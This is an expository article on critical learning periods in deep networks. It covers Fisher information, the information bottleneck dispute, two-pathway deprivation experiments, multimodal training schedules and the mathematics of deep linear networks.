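Training on blurred pictures barely changes the Fisher information in the lowest layers, although the first layer's filters look clearly different afterward. This can happen because Fisher information measures how strongly the output depends on a layer, not what the layer's units detect. Achille and colleagues see a parallel in animals, where deprivation changes V1 much more than the retina or the higher visual areas.

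The term "loss of information plasticity" describes what happened in these networks but doesn't explain why the layers stopped adjusting. Achille and colleagues look for an explanation in the loss surface. If every possible setting of the weights is a point on a map and the loss is the height of the ground, training is a walk downhill. The Fisher matrix approximates the curvature of this ground, so a high trace means steep, narrow terrain. In their account, a network first passes through narrow bottlenecks as it learns useful features, then enters a wide, flat valley. If the training images change after that, the network is trapped in a valley that doesn't suit the new ones.

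This remains a hypothesis, since Achille and colleagues measured curvature along the route but did not look for the walls that are supposed to trap the network. Curvature also describes the surface only locally. A later alternative, the learning coefficient of singular learning theory, also accounts for directions without any curvature. Achille and colleagues reject the simpler idea that blur draws the network towards one bad solution, because a network would then either escape completely or fail completely, but the damage increased smoothly with the length of the blur.

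They also compare the trace with the density of synapses, the contacts between neurons, in the visual cortex of macaques. Rakic and colleagues found in 1986 that this density rises rapidly early in development and then declines throughout life as the brain prunes its connections. The curves have a similar shape, but synapse density measures how many connections exist, and the network keeps all its connections when the trace falls. The smooth line through the macaque data comes from the same flexible four-parameter formula as the kitten curve.

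### Forgetting or growing confidence

Fisher information can also fall as a network learns, as the one-weight example shows. At $w=4$, the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.982, and $F$ drops from 0.25 to about 0.018 because a small disturbance barely changes a probability already close to 1. If "yes" is the right answer, the network has learned it without forgetting anything, and its connection is stronger than before.

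The same thing can happen in a larger network. Let $h$ be the score that a two-class network computes before turning it into a probability. Then

$$\mathrm{tr}(F)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla_w h\|^2\,\big]$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks as the network becomes more confident, and $\|\nabla_w h\|^2$ measures how strongly the score depends on the weights. If the network were pruning its connections, the second factor should fall. We can't tell from the trace alone which factor has changed.

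The closest published test is in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021). They trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures until it classified 99% of them correctly, and tracked the *sharpness*, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. With a squared-error loss, which lacks the confidence factor $p(1-p)$, sharpness rose throughout training apart from a brief dip at the start. With cross-entropy, which Achille and colleagues used, it rose and then dropped near the end. Cohen and colleagues traced the drop to the confidence factor. A related measure built only from the gradients of the scores kept rising, so the scores were becoming more dependent on the weights while the curvature fell.

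This supports the confidence explanation but doesn't prove it. Cohen and colleagues measured the largest curvature, not the trace, and saw it drop when the network had almost finished fitting its training pictures. They also used the whole training set for each step. A direct test would track the two factors separately in a network that has a critical period. Confidence might also explain why networks trained on blurred pictures keep a higher trace, if they remain less certain of their answers. But it explains the shift between layers poorly. For any given picture, the factor $p(1-p)$ is the same in every layer, so it largely cancels out when researchers compare the layers' shares.

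The layer comparison has a different weakness, which comes from batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals in a layer to a standard average and spread. If all the weights feeding into this step double, the rescaling cancels the change and the output stays the same. But a disturbance of fixed size is then half as large relative to the weights, so the gradient halves and the Fisher information falls to a quarter. Achille and colleagues used networks with both batch normalisation and weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights. A layer's share of the Fisher information could therefore change because its weights had grown or shrunk, even if the network still computed the same function.

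Cohen and colleagues found that batch normalisation can considerably change how curvature develops during training. When it was combined with squared-error loss, sharpness sometimes started high and fell sharply as soon as training began. But batch normalisation can't be the only cause of an early peak in the trace. In *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2021) also observed one in a ResNet-18 that used Fixup, a way of setting the starting weights so that such networks can train without normalisation. Researchers could check the shift between layers by disturbing each weight in proportion to its size, which would remove the effect of scale.

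In *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) accept that any measure of information in the weights depends on which disturbances the researcher chooses, and say that Fisher information alone does not directly indicate how well a network will do on new data. But they offer two results in favour of reading it as information. In a small network that learned to separate points on a plane, Fisher information rose as the boundary between the classes became more complex, with small bumps when the network learned a new feature. A ResNet-18 trained on only some of the ten CIFAR-10 classes also ended with a lower Fisher trace than one trained on all ten, but this result is ambiguous because a task with fewer classes is easier and may leave the network more confident.

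### The dispute over two phases of learning

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, had described two phases before Achille and colleagues did. They measured information in the *activations*, the values that the units produce in response to an input. Their measure was mutual information, $I(X;T)$, the number of bits that the activity $T$ of a layer reveals about the input $X$. Their networks had up to seven small hidden layers and classified 4,096 possible patterns of twelve binary inputs. The layers gained information about the correct label in a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer compression phase.

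Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also attributed compression to the randomness of training on small batches, which makes the weights wander once the error is low. They believed that compression is largely why deep networks can avoid overfitting, which is fitting the training examples but doing poorly on new ones.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, dispute that this account holds in general. Their basic objection is that a network without internal noise usually has infinite mutual information between its inputs and activations, because even tiny differences in activity can identify the input. To get a finite number, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each unit's activity into 30 bins. Their units used the tanh function, which flattens out near −1 and 1. As the weights grow, more activity lands in the two outermost bins, and the measured information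 falls.

Saxe and colleagues show this with a single tanh unit. As its one weight increases, the measured information first rises and then falls to about one bit, the information in a coin toss. The information only rises if the unit instead uses ReLU, which flattens out only for negative values and is the function in the networks of Achille and colleagues. The two sides also argued in the public reviews of an earlier version. According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), an exact analysis of networks with a limited set of activity values, the reply to Saxe and colleagues included the charge that they "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". But Saxe and colleagues also found no compression in linear networks, where they could calculate the information exactly after assuming a fixed amount of noise.

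In their other experiments, tanh networks compressed just as much when every step used the whole training set, which removes the randomness that supposedly causes compression. Compression also wasn't reliably linked to its supposed benefit, better performance on new data. Some tanh networks compressed and still overfitted, while some linear networks did well on new data without compressing. In a task with 30 useful inputs and 70 useless ones, a linear network lost information about the useless inputs while it was learning the useful ones, rather than in a separate phase.

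Fisher information avoids the problem of infinite values, and Saxe and colleagues say that approaches based on the weights may escape their objection. Achille and colleagues regard their result as independent support for some of Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's claims, partly because low Fisher information in the weights limits how much useful information the activations can carry. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which defends the two phases, also cites the Fisher result as evidence for them. However, this independent support is weaker than it looks, because the one-weight example has much the same flaw as the single tanh unit. In both, a growing weight pushes a function onto its flat part, and the measured information falls. Even a ReLU network has such a function at its output, to turn scores into probabilities.

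Later work treats the two phases as a pattern that appears in some networks. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) adjusted the measurement to the range of each network's activity and found compression even in networks whose activation functions don't flatten out. But the amount varied greatly with the random starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better performance on new data. The review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) calls the results for networks trained on labelled data inconsistent, and reports that the fall in mutual information is essentially a geometric effect in which activity patterns move closer together.

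In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) looked for the phases in large language models. In OLMo2 models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, information about the input first rose and then fell. A general growth in activity could not have produced the fall, because they measured only the direction of each activity pattern. In the 7-billion model, the change came at about the time the loss levelled off. The 1-billion model completed the first phase but failed to compress properly. Across 47 models, those that kept more predictive information for each bit of information about the input tended to score higher on benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52. This gives renewed support to the link between compression and performance, but only as a correlation, and does not support the earlier claim that random training steps cause compression.

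### Catastrophic Fisher explosion

Jastrzębski and colleagues trained image classifiers with different learning rates and recorded the trace early on, at about the time it peaked. Networks with a higher early trace ended with lower test accuracy, so even if a high trace shows that a network is acquiring information, a larger early rise is not necessarily better. A very small learning rate produced both a steep early rise and severe overfitting, which they call *catastrophic Fisher explosion*. In these runs the early phase lasted only two to seven epochs, so the timing of the peak depends on the network and the training settings.

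To test whether the trace itself matters, the researchers added a penalty to the loss that keeps the trace low. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the network VGG-11 reached 45.9% accuracy with a well-chosen learning rate and 36.9% with a much smaller one. Adding the penalty at the smaller rate raised accuracy to 49.9%. The penalty also improved four out of five networks that already had a good learning rate. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the trace directly. It also complicates the idea of a useful "memorization" phase, since networks with a smaller peak in the trace learned better.

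The penalty seems to help partly by reducing memorisation of wrong labels. When Jastrzębski and colleagues gave a quarter of the training pictures random labels, the penalty slowed learning on those pictures more than on the others and raised VGG-11's test accuracy from 41.7% to 60.2%. This fits the high trace that Achille and colleagues found in blurred networks, which they also attributed to memorisation. But a penalty computed from completely random labels worked about as well as one that used the model's own predictions, so small gradients early in training may matter more than Fisher information itself.

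Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness rose during training until it reached about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then stayed near that level. Training steps become unstable above that level, so a smaller learning rate allows greater sharpness. The exact limit applies to training on the whole dataset at once, but the learning rate also strongly affects curvature in ordinary training. The shrinking learning rate in the critical-period experiments should therefore have allowed curvature to rise, so it is an unlikely cause of the fall in the trace. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that sharpness affects performance on new data, and Achille and colleagues suspect that the final sharpness may be only a by-product of what happens early in training.

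Jastrzębski and colleagues varied when the penalty started, from the first epoch to the 128th. A short delay sometimes helped slightly, but a penalty that started late could no longer make up for a learning rate that was too small. They also trained two networks for 20 epochs, one with a low trace and one with a high trace, and then continued training each one eight times under identical settings. The runs that began from the low-trace network ended in flatter parts of the loss surface.

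## Depriving one of two inputs

In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) gave a network two inputs and blurred one of them. This is closer to the kitten experiment than blurring the whole picture, which cannot reproduce the competition between a kitten's open and closed eyes.

They wanted to know how networks learn to combine sources of information. Some information is *synergistic*, meaning that neither source contains it alone. In a random-dot stereogram, for example, each eye sees a meaningless field of dots, and a shape appears only when the brain combines the two views.

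### The two-pathway network

The network, Split-ResNet, begins with two copies of the early layers of ResNet-18. One copy receives the left 16 columns of each CIFAR-10 image, and the other receives the right 16. The remaining layers process the sum of the two pathways' outputs. The two halves are equally informative on average, so any imbalance between the pathways after training should come from the deficit.

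To imitate a cataract in one eye, Kleinman and colleagues blurred the right half of each picture as strongly as Achille and colleagues had blurred whole pictures. After $N$ epochs, they trained the network for another 180 epochs with both halves clear. The learning rate started at 0.075 and fell by 3% per epoch, but a fixed rate of 0.0005 gave similar results.

An animal's eyes see largely the same scene, so the animal can ignore one of them and still recognise most objects. Split-ResNet has more to gain from using both inputs, because each of its pathways receives a part of the picture that the other never gets.

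### Relative source variance

Accuracy does not reliably show whether the network still uses the right half, because the left half is often enough to identify the object. Kleinman and colleagues therefore devised a score for single units, *relative source variance* (RSV), and applied it to the last layer before the classifier.

The experimenter fixes one left half, pairs it with right halves from many pictures, and records the activity of a unit each time. The variance of these values, $V_R$, measures how much the unit depends on the right half. Fixing a right half and varying the left gives a second variance, $V_L$, in the same way. The score compares the two:

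$$\mathrm{RSV}=\frac{V_R-V_L}{V_R+V_L}$$

A unit scores 1 if it responds only to the right half, −1 if it responds only to the left, and 0 if it depends equally on both. Kleinman and colleagues repeated the calculation for many fixed halves and plotted all the units' scores in a histogram.

Suppose a unit has activities of 1, 3, 5 and 7 for four different right halves. Their mean is 4 and their variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. Four different left halves give activities of 3, 4, 5 and 6, with a variance of 1.25. The score is (5 − 1.25)/(5 + 1.25) = 0.6, so the unit responds more to the right half but still responds to the left. If the unit stopped responding to the right half, the first variance would be 0 and the score would be −1.

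The score is a ratio, so it doesn't show how strongly a unit responds. A score of 0 also doesn't prove that a unit extracts synergistic information, since a unit that merely adds two separate signals can score 0. Another limitation is that the test pairs halves of different pictures, a combination that normal training never includes.

### The deprived pathway

After normal training, the scores clustered around 0. After a long enough blur they clustered around −1, meaning the units had become insensitive to the deprived pathway, even though the right half had been clear for the last 180 epochs. Final accuracy also fell as the blur grew longer, but much less, because the network could still do well with the left half alone.

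A second measurement supports this reading without relying on mismatched halves. Kleinman and colleagues trained other networks with each half randomly hidden 10% of the time. They subtracted each network's loss from $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, the information needed to name one of ten equally common classes, to calculate how much information about the class the network could extract. After a long blur, the network could no longer identify the class from the right half.

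Kleinman and colleagues think the shape of the loss surface keeps the network from unlearning its early solution. There may be a simpler reason. *Multimodal Classification via Total Correlation Maximization* (2026) describes it in networks that learn from sound and video together. Once one source predicts the labels well, the other needs to supply only what is still missing, so training hardly develops it. In Split-ResNet, the left pathway has a head start of $N$ epochs. If it already classifies most of the training pictures correctly when the blur ends, few errors remain to drive learning on the right.

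Kleinman and colleagues built pathways from one, two or three blocks of convolutional layers and found more lasting damage in the deeper networks. As in the single-input experiments, each added block also doubled the number of filters, so depth was not the only difference. The researchers emphasise depth because inputs to a linear network interact during learning only if the network has more than one layer, which *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) works out mathematically.

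### An artificial squint

In another experiment, both halves stayed sharp but came from different pictures. Kleinman and colleagues liken this to a squint, in which misaligned eyes send the brain views that don't match. The network had to name either the left picture or the right one, chosen at random. Each pathway could therefore learn useful features, but combining features from the two pathways didn't help.

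This deficit pushed the scores to both extremes. Some units responded only to the left half and others only to the right, and the split persisted through later training on matching halves. Accuracy fell again, but less than after the one-sided blur.

The training set-up encouraged units to specialise in one half of the input. Kleinman and colleagues gave this network separate outputs for the left picture, the right picture and both together, and during the deficit they trained whichever output matched the label. A unit feeding the "left" output does best if it ignores the right half, so the specialisation during the deficit is unsurprising. The units also stayed specialised after the halves matched again, which is more informative.

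Kleinman and colleagues compare both histograms with Torsten Wiesel's recordings from single neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. In monkeys deprived of clear vision in one eye, most cells responded to the other eye. In monkeys with a squint, the cells divided into two groups, each driven by one eye. These matches are better evidence of a shared effect than the similar sensitivity curves for kittens and networks trained on blurred images, because two different deficits produced two different patterns in the networks and each matched the corresponding pattern in monkeys. But the match was judged visually, and the comparison is between the last layer of a network and the first visual area of the cortex.

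A network can classify photographs without synergistic information, so Kleinman and colleagues turned to video, where it matters more. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to recognise 400 kinds of human action from two frames of a clip. Motion shows up only in the difference between the frames. During the deficit, which lasted 20 of the 120 training epochs, the two frames came from unrelated clips. An early deficit lowered final accuracy by up to 20%, while later ones did less harm. All these networks had the same number of normal epochs, so the difference in harm came from the timing of the deficit.

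### Reconstructing one view from the other

These results led Kleinman and colleagues to suspect that the sources compete to solve the task, and that a task that rewards using them together would protect the network. They cut both video frames into patches, hid three quarters of the patches, and trained the transformer to fill in the gaps. When a hidden part of one frame is visible in the other, the network can fill it in more accurately by using the other frame. The reconstructions confirmed that it did.

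This training lasted 800 epochs, including a 200-epoch deficit with unrelated frames. The network then trained for 20 epochs on the action labels. The deficit had little effect on final accuracy whenever it occurred, and Kleinman and colleagues conclude that the network had no critical period.

The remedy worked, but the comparison doesn't show that reconstruction across the frames was responsible. In the network trained on labels throughout, the deficit broke the link between the frames and also gave them a label that was wrong for one of the two. The reconstruction network had no labels during its deficit, and each frame could still be used to predict its own missing patches. The reconstruction network also had at least 600 epochs of matching frames, compared with 100 for the other network. A fairer test would include a third network that reconstructs each frame only from itself.

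A divided histogram of RSV scores is not always a sign of damage. Even with no deficit, reconstruction training produced two groups of units with different preferences in this network, and training on the labels made the units only slightly more balanced.

### Training separately or together

Engineers often train one network on text and another on images, then join them. Kleinman and colleagues compare this to the artificial squint, because each network learns without matching input from the other. They warn that such models may fail to encode synergistic information, and advise training on all the sources together from the start.

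In smaller networks, the pathway for one input can stay weak even when both inputs are trained together. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition*, trained networks to recognise emotions from video and sound recordings of actors. The jointly trained network learned quickly from the sound, but its video pathway stayed weak. It reached 35.1% accuracy on video alone, and doubling the training time raised this only to 35.4%.

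Huang and colleagues based a fix on the critical-period work. They tracked the Fisher information of the audio pathway and, while that information was rising fast, added a penalty that kept the pathway's weights from changing too much. Accuracy on video alone rose to 49.7%, and accuracy on sound and video together rose from 66.6% to 71.9%. Applying the penalty only outside this early period raised the combined accuracy to just 67.2%. The biological effect thus led to a practical gain, but a simpler change, giving each pathway its own loss in addition to the shared one, raised video accuracy further, to 55.2%.

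Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion*, contradict the advice more directly. Using the same recordings, they trained the two pathways separately before joining them. With 5 epochs of audio training, extending the video training from 1 epoch to 100 raised final accuracy from 60.1% to 81.3%. Their theory also predicts that giving one source too much early training reverses the problem by making that source dominate.

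The two findings are compatible. Kleinman and colleagues deliberately used equally informative sources, so separate training had no imbalance to correct and could only delay learning to combine them. Sound and video are unequal, and training separately helps with the source that the network learns more slowly. Joint training can also hurt performance with other sensors. In *SiMO* (2026), an object-detection network trained jointly on cameras and LiDAR, which measures distance with lasers, did worse than the best network trained on LiDAR alone.

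For large models that handle text and images, the question is usually when to add images during training. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares three schedules with the same total number of image tokens, the small pieces into which images are divided. The visual reasoning score was 43.8 with images included from the start, 40.7 with images added halfway through training, and 39.0 with images added after 80% of it. The score for reading text in images also fell, from 65.7 with the earliest schedule to 61.5 with the latest.

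Han, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, looked for the cause inside such models. They trained models on 0 to 800 billion tokens of text, then gave each the same 200 billion tokens of mixed text and images. After a longer text-only phase, the layers reserved for images were less active, and the models gave less weight to image tokens when answering. Han and colleagues call this "vision laziness". It resembles the shift in Split-ResNet, where units also came to rely on the source with the head start.

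The effect on performance was small in their largest comparison, between two models with 13.5 billion weights, each trained on 2 trillion tokens. One model saw images from the start and the other only after 60% of training, but both saw the same number of image tokens. The early model averaged 41.4 on visual tests and the late one 40.7. This is weak evidence because they trained each model only once. Their standard schedule also lowers the learning rate during training, so the late model probably learned from its images in smaller steps.

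Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, even found an advantage to adding images late. Among models with a billion weights, those that trained on text first and captioned images afterwards ended with a lower loss on captions than the others (0.87 against 0.97). But they did not do consistently better on questions about pictures, and their loss on text nearly doubled because the last phase of training contained no plain text. They lost much of what they had learned early, whereas a critical period would have left them worse at the material that came late.

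Both of these studies fed images through a separately pretrained encoder, so even their "early" models did not learn everything together. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) make a cleaner comparison in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*. They trained some models from scratch on text and images, and started others from a language model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens of text. The second group began with a lead, whereas it should have fallen behind if the text-only phase had permanently prevented it from combining the two sources. The models trained from scratch needed up to 100 billion tokens to catch up on image captions, and up to a trillion on plain text and on documents that mix text with pictures.

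Text may be a better preparation for images than the squint comparison suggests. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) reports that language models learn about the visual world from text alone, and that a relatively small amount of image training lets them use this knowledge. The reasoning part of this ability comes mostly from code, mathematics and academic writing. The model also receives no misleading images during a text-only phase, so its situation is closer to that of a kitten raised in the dark than to that of a kitten with a clouded eye.

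## A mathematical model of the competition between inputs

In the two-input image networks, a pathway with a head start tended to keep it, but those networks are too complicated for anyone to derive this from the equations of training. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto studied a network simple enough for that derivation.

### Deep linear networks

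In an ordinary network, each unit sets negative sums to zero. A *deep linear network* leaves out this step, so each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, or table of weights. Multiplying by several matrices has the same effect as multiplying once by their product, so the extra layers don't let the network compute anything new, but they do change how it learns. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solved the equations that describe training in these networks and found the same long plateaus and sudden improvements that occur in nonlinear ones.

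These networks have no biochemistry and don't age. Their units can't get stuck at zero, and the learning rate in these experiments was constant. Every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum, so training can't end in a poor one. Any lasting effect of an early deficit must therefore have another cause.

The mathematics splits a task into independent *features*, each of which links a pattern in the input to a pattern in the output. A feature's *singular value* is its strength. *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022) uses a task with eight items and 15 properties. One property belongs to every item, two belong to half the items each, four to a pair each, and eight to a single item each. The strongest feature, with a singular value of about 3.9, reflects what the items have in common. The next (2.6) separates the two halves,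 two more (1.7 each) separate the pairs within each half, and the last four (1 each) separate the items within each pair.

Stronger features are learned sooner. In a two-layer linear network that starts with 0.01 of each feature, a feature of strength 10 is half learned after 0.35 units of time, and one of strength 2 after 1.32. (The learning rate determines how many training steps make up one unit.)

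### The pathway equations

The model has two pathways, A and B. Both receive the same input $x$, and the network adds their outputs:

$$y=\big(W_a^{D}\cdots W_a^{1}+W_b^{D}\cdots W_b^{1}\big)\,x$$

Each $W$ is the weight matrix of one layer, and the depth $D$ is the number of layers in a pathway. The pathways share the same input, so the model resembles two eyes looking at the same scene more than Split-ResNet does.

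If the weights start out aligned with the features, each feature develops independently of the others. Take a feature of strength $s$. Let $p_a$ be the strength with which pathway A's last layer carries it, $q_a$ the strength in each earlier layer, and $k_a=p_a q_a^{D-1}$ the pathway's total share. Then

$$\frac{dq_a}{dt}=q_a^{D-2}\,p_a\,(s-k_a-k_b),\qquad \frac{dp_a}{dt}=q_a^{D-1}\,(s-k_a-k_b)$$

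and the same equations hold for B with the letters swapped. The bracket is the part of the feature that the network still has to learn. It is the same for both pathways, so whatever one of them learns reduces the error that drives the other.

During training, $q_a^2-p_a^2$ stays constant. If the weights start out balanced, with $p_a=q_a$, they stay balanced and the share is $k_a=q_a^D$. Its rate of change is $D\,q_a^{D-1}$ times that of $q_a$, which gives a single equation for each pathway:

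$$\frac{dk}{dt}=D\,k^{\,2-2/D}\,(s-k_a-k_b)$$

Here $k$ is the pathway's share of the feature. At depth 1 the factor $k^{2-2/D}$ equals 1, so both pathways grow at the same speed. In deeper networks, a pathway grows faster the more of the feature it already has.

### A worked example

Suppose a feature has strength 10 and both pathways start with a share of 0.01. Pathway B's weights are frozen until A's share reaches 1. Both pathways then learn until their shares add up to 10.

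| Depth | A's growth rate relative to B's when the freeze ends | What stays constant afterwards | Final share of A | Final share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $k_a-k_b$ | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 100 | $k_a/k_b$ | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 464 | $k_a^{-1/3}-k_b^{-1/3}$ | 9.99 | 0.014 |

At depth 1, A is ahead by 0.99 when the freeze ends, and the pathways split the remaining 8.99 equally. At depth 2, A's share is 100 times B's and stays that way, so B ends up with about 1% of the feature. At depth 3, B hardly grows before A has learned nearly everything.

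Deeper networks also start more slowly, so A takes longer to reach 1 (0.10 units of time at depth 1, 0.24 at depth 2 and 0.37 at depth 3), which makes the freeze longer. But depth still matters if B is frozen for exactly 0.1 units in each network. The final shares are then 5.5 and 4.5 at depth 1, 8.8 and 1.2 at depth 2, and 9.7 and 0.3 at depth 3.

Kleinman and colleagues say that deep linear networks avoid vanishing gradients, among other defects, but B has a closely related problem. Its corrections are small because its own weights are small, and they stay small as long as A is reducing the error.

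A small initial advantage can also produce a winner without a freeze. If B is never frozen but A starts with 0.011 instead of 0.010, A ends with 5.2 of the feature at depth 2, 6.7 at depth 3 and 8.5 at depth 4. Shi and colleagues found that in networks of depth 7 with random starting weights, the strongest features usually ended up in one pathway or the other at random. They point to AlexNet, whose designers divided it between two processors. One half learned mostly about colour and the other mostly about texture. In a deep network, an early deficit may therefore determine which pathway wins a feature that one of them would have won anyway.

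### Why a late freeze does nothing

Once the network has learned the feature, $s-k_a-k_b$ is zero and neither pathway changes, so freezing one of them makes no difference. A freeze shortly before that point has little effect. For example, if both pathways have reached 4.95 when B is frozen, A learns the last 0.1 alone, and A and B end at 5.05 and 4.95. The equations contain no decline in plasticity with age, so late freezes have little effect only because little or nothing is left to learn.

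This result depends on how the researchers defined the deficit. They describe it as similar to closing an eye, but during the freeze only B's learning stops, and its output still counts towards the total. The difference is small early in training, when B's output is close to zero, but large later. If both pathways have reached 5 and B's output is then removed for a long time, A grows to 10 to compensate. When B's output returns, the total is 15, and both pathways shrink until it is 10 again. At depth 2 they shrink in proportion and end at 6.7 and 3.3. Removing B's output late in training would therefore leave a clear imbalance, whereas closing an adult cat's eye changes ocular dominance far less than closing a kitten's.

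### Early, middle and late deficits

Kleinman and colleagues first simulated the equations from 100 random starting points at network depths from 2 to 13. Freezing B for the first 15 epochs shifted the feature towards A, and the shift was larger in deeper networks. Freezing B from epoch 100 to 115 had a negligible effect.

They then trained a real linear network on the task with eight items. Each pathway had four layers of 100 units, and B was frozen for 150 epochs. When the freeze began at epoch 0, A learned all eight features. When it began at epoch 400, the pathways had already learned the four strongest features in equal shares, and the freeze affected only the four weakest, which separate the items within each pair. A freeze that began at epoch 750 changed nothing. The measured shares closely followed the curves the equations predicted.

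The middle freeze suggests that a network has no single critical period. Each feature is vulnerable until the network has learned it, so its critical period lasts longer if the feature is weak than if it is strong. Vision also has several critical periods, but the order in which visual abilities develop predicts them less reliably.

Networks with ordinary nonlinear units gave similar results. In networks whose units set negative sums to zero, a middle freeze also slightly affected features the network had already partly learned.

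### Guillery's experiment

In 1972, R. W. Guillery closed one eye of an animal and injured a small part of the retina of the other. The closed eye later took over only the part of the visual field that the open eye had lost to the injury. This suggests that a deprived eye loses its connections only where the other eye competes with it.

To reproduce this, Kleinman and colleagues froze pathway B for the first 200 epochs and permanently removed the second-strongest feature from pathway A. After the freeze, B learned only that feature.

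This result is inevitable because each feature has its own pair of equations. If A contributes nothing to a feature, the error for that feature stays at its full size until B can learn the feature. The simulation therefore illustrates competition well but is a weak test of the model. The simulated damage also differs from a retinal injury because it removes a distinction between groups of items rather than a place in the visual field.

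More recent evidence from animals also suggests competition. *Monocular deprivation induces dendritic spine elimination in the developing mouse visual cortex* reports the effects of closing one eye for three days in four-week-old mice. The closure increased the loss of dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths through which neurons receive signals, only in the part of the visual cortex where both eyes compete. In the part that receives input from only the closed eye, neurons lost 10.4% of their spines, compared with 9.3% in normal mice, a difference small enough to be chance.

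The model also agrees with the observation, which Wiesel repeated in his Nobel lecture, that closing one eye affects the visual cortex more than closing both. If both pathways in the model are frozen, they resume from the same point and still share the feature equally. But the model predicts no harm in this case, whereas closing both eyes does harm kittens and ferrets.

### What stays changed

In all these experiments, the network ends up computing the right answer. The shares still add up to 10, whether they are 5 and 5 or 9.99 and 0.014. Only the split between the pathways has changed permanently. Training doesn't correct it, because every split that adds up to 10 has the same loss.

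This resembles amblyopia, in which a person with one weak eye can manage most tasks with both eyes open, but the loss becomes obvious when the good eye is covered. Likewise, if an experimenter removed pathway A after an early freeze, pathway B would supply almost nothing. But the model can't explain why early blur lowers the overall accuracy of an image network.

*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) distinguishes these critical periods from cases where a whole network gradually becomes harder to train. In the pathway model, researchers create a defect in half of the network, and the other half compensates for it. Pathway B also keeps its ability to learn, as the Guillery simulation shows.

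Kleinman and colleagues used a different linear model in their earlier paper on two inputs, and in that model even the division of labour recovers. Each input is a separate source, and all the sources feed into one shared hidden layer. Removing one source changes the features of the task, because a feature can combine several sources. In their example, training without one source kept the network from learning to use another during the early phase. A network with only one layer of weights did not show this effect, because the correction to each weight depends only on that weight and its own source.

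The disturbance is temporary because the shared-layer network has only one best solution, which fixes the total weight for each source. Any departure from that solution increases the error, so training corrects it. In the pathway model, the two pathways' contributions must add up to a fixed sum, but each pathway's share can vary, so a lopsided solution lasts only because the two pathways can do the same job.

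### Larger steps and unequal weights

The pathway equations describe training in infinitely small steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, found that larger steps can undo the split. They calculated the sharpness, or greatest curvature, of the loss at each solution. When one pathway carries the whole feature, the sharpness is

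$$D\,s^{\,2-2/D}$$

If $H$ pathways share the feature equally, the sharpness is multiplied by $H^{2/D-1}$, which is less than 1 at any depth above 2.

In the worked example at depth 3, the sharpness is 64.6 if A has the whole feature and 51.3 if the pathways share it equally. Training at a learning rate $\eta$ is stable only if the sharpness is below $2/\eta$, so at learning rates between 0.031 and 0.039 the equal solution is stable and the one-sided solution is not.

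Kim and Lee observed this in simulations with two pathways of 20 layers. One pathway first took over the feature, as the original theory predicts. The weights then began to oscillate, and over many steps the oscillations moved strength to the weaker pathway. A three-layer nonlinear network behaved the same way. If the learning rate were too large, a step would flip the sign of the dominant pathway and disrupt the process.

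Kim and Lee gave one pathway a head start through its initial weights or its depth, without freezing the other. But in the equations, later training depends only on the current weights, so large steps should also undo a lead that comes from a freeze. For the task with eight items and four-layer pathways, the one-sided solution would become unstable at a learning rate of about 0.066, which is higher than the 0.01 that Kleinman and colleagues used. The division of labour they describe is therefore permanent only if training continues in small steps.

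The starting weights matter too. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, studied a linear network with two hidden units, each of which acts as a pathway of depth 2. They defined a unit's imbalance as its squared output weight minus the sum of its squared input weights. The imbalance stays constant during training, and a unit with a larger imbalance learns faster. If one unit starts with a much larger imbalance than the other, it can learn the whole feature before the other has begun. A network with only two layers of weights can therefore produce a clear winner without any freeze. This weakens Kleinman and colleagues' conclusion that critical periods depend mainly on depth and the structure of the data.

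### When early training harms generalisation

To study lasting harm to performance, Kleinman and colleagues used *matrix completion*, the problem of filling in the missing entries of a table. For example, a film service has some of its customers' ratings and wants to predict the rest. If a few underlying tastes explain the ratings, the full table has a low *rank*, meaning it is the sum of a small number of features.

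The network is the product of $D$ weight matrices. Training compares this product with the visible entries only, so many tables fit them perfectly. The test is whether the network also fills in the hidden entries correctly. A deep network that starts from small weights tends to find a table of low rank because strong features grow quickly while weak ones stay near zero, which is also why one pathway wins.

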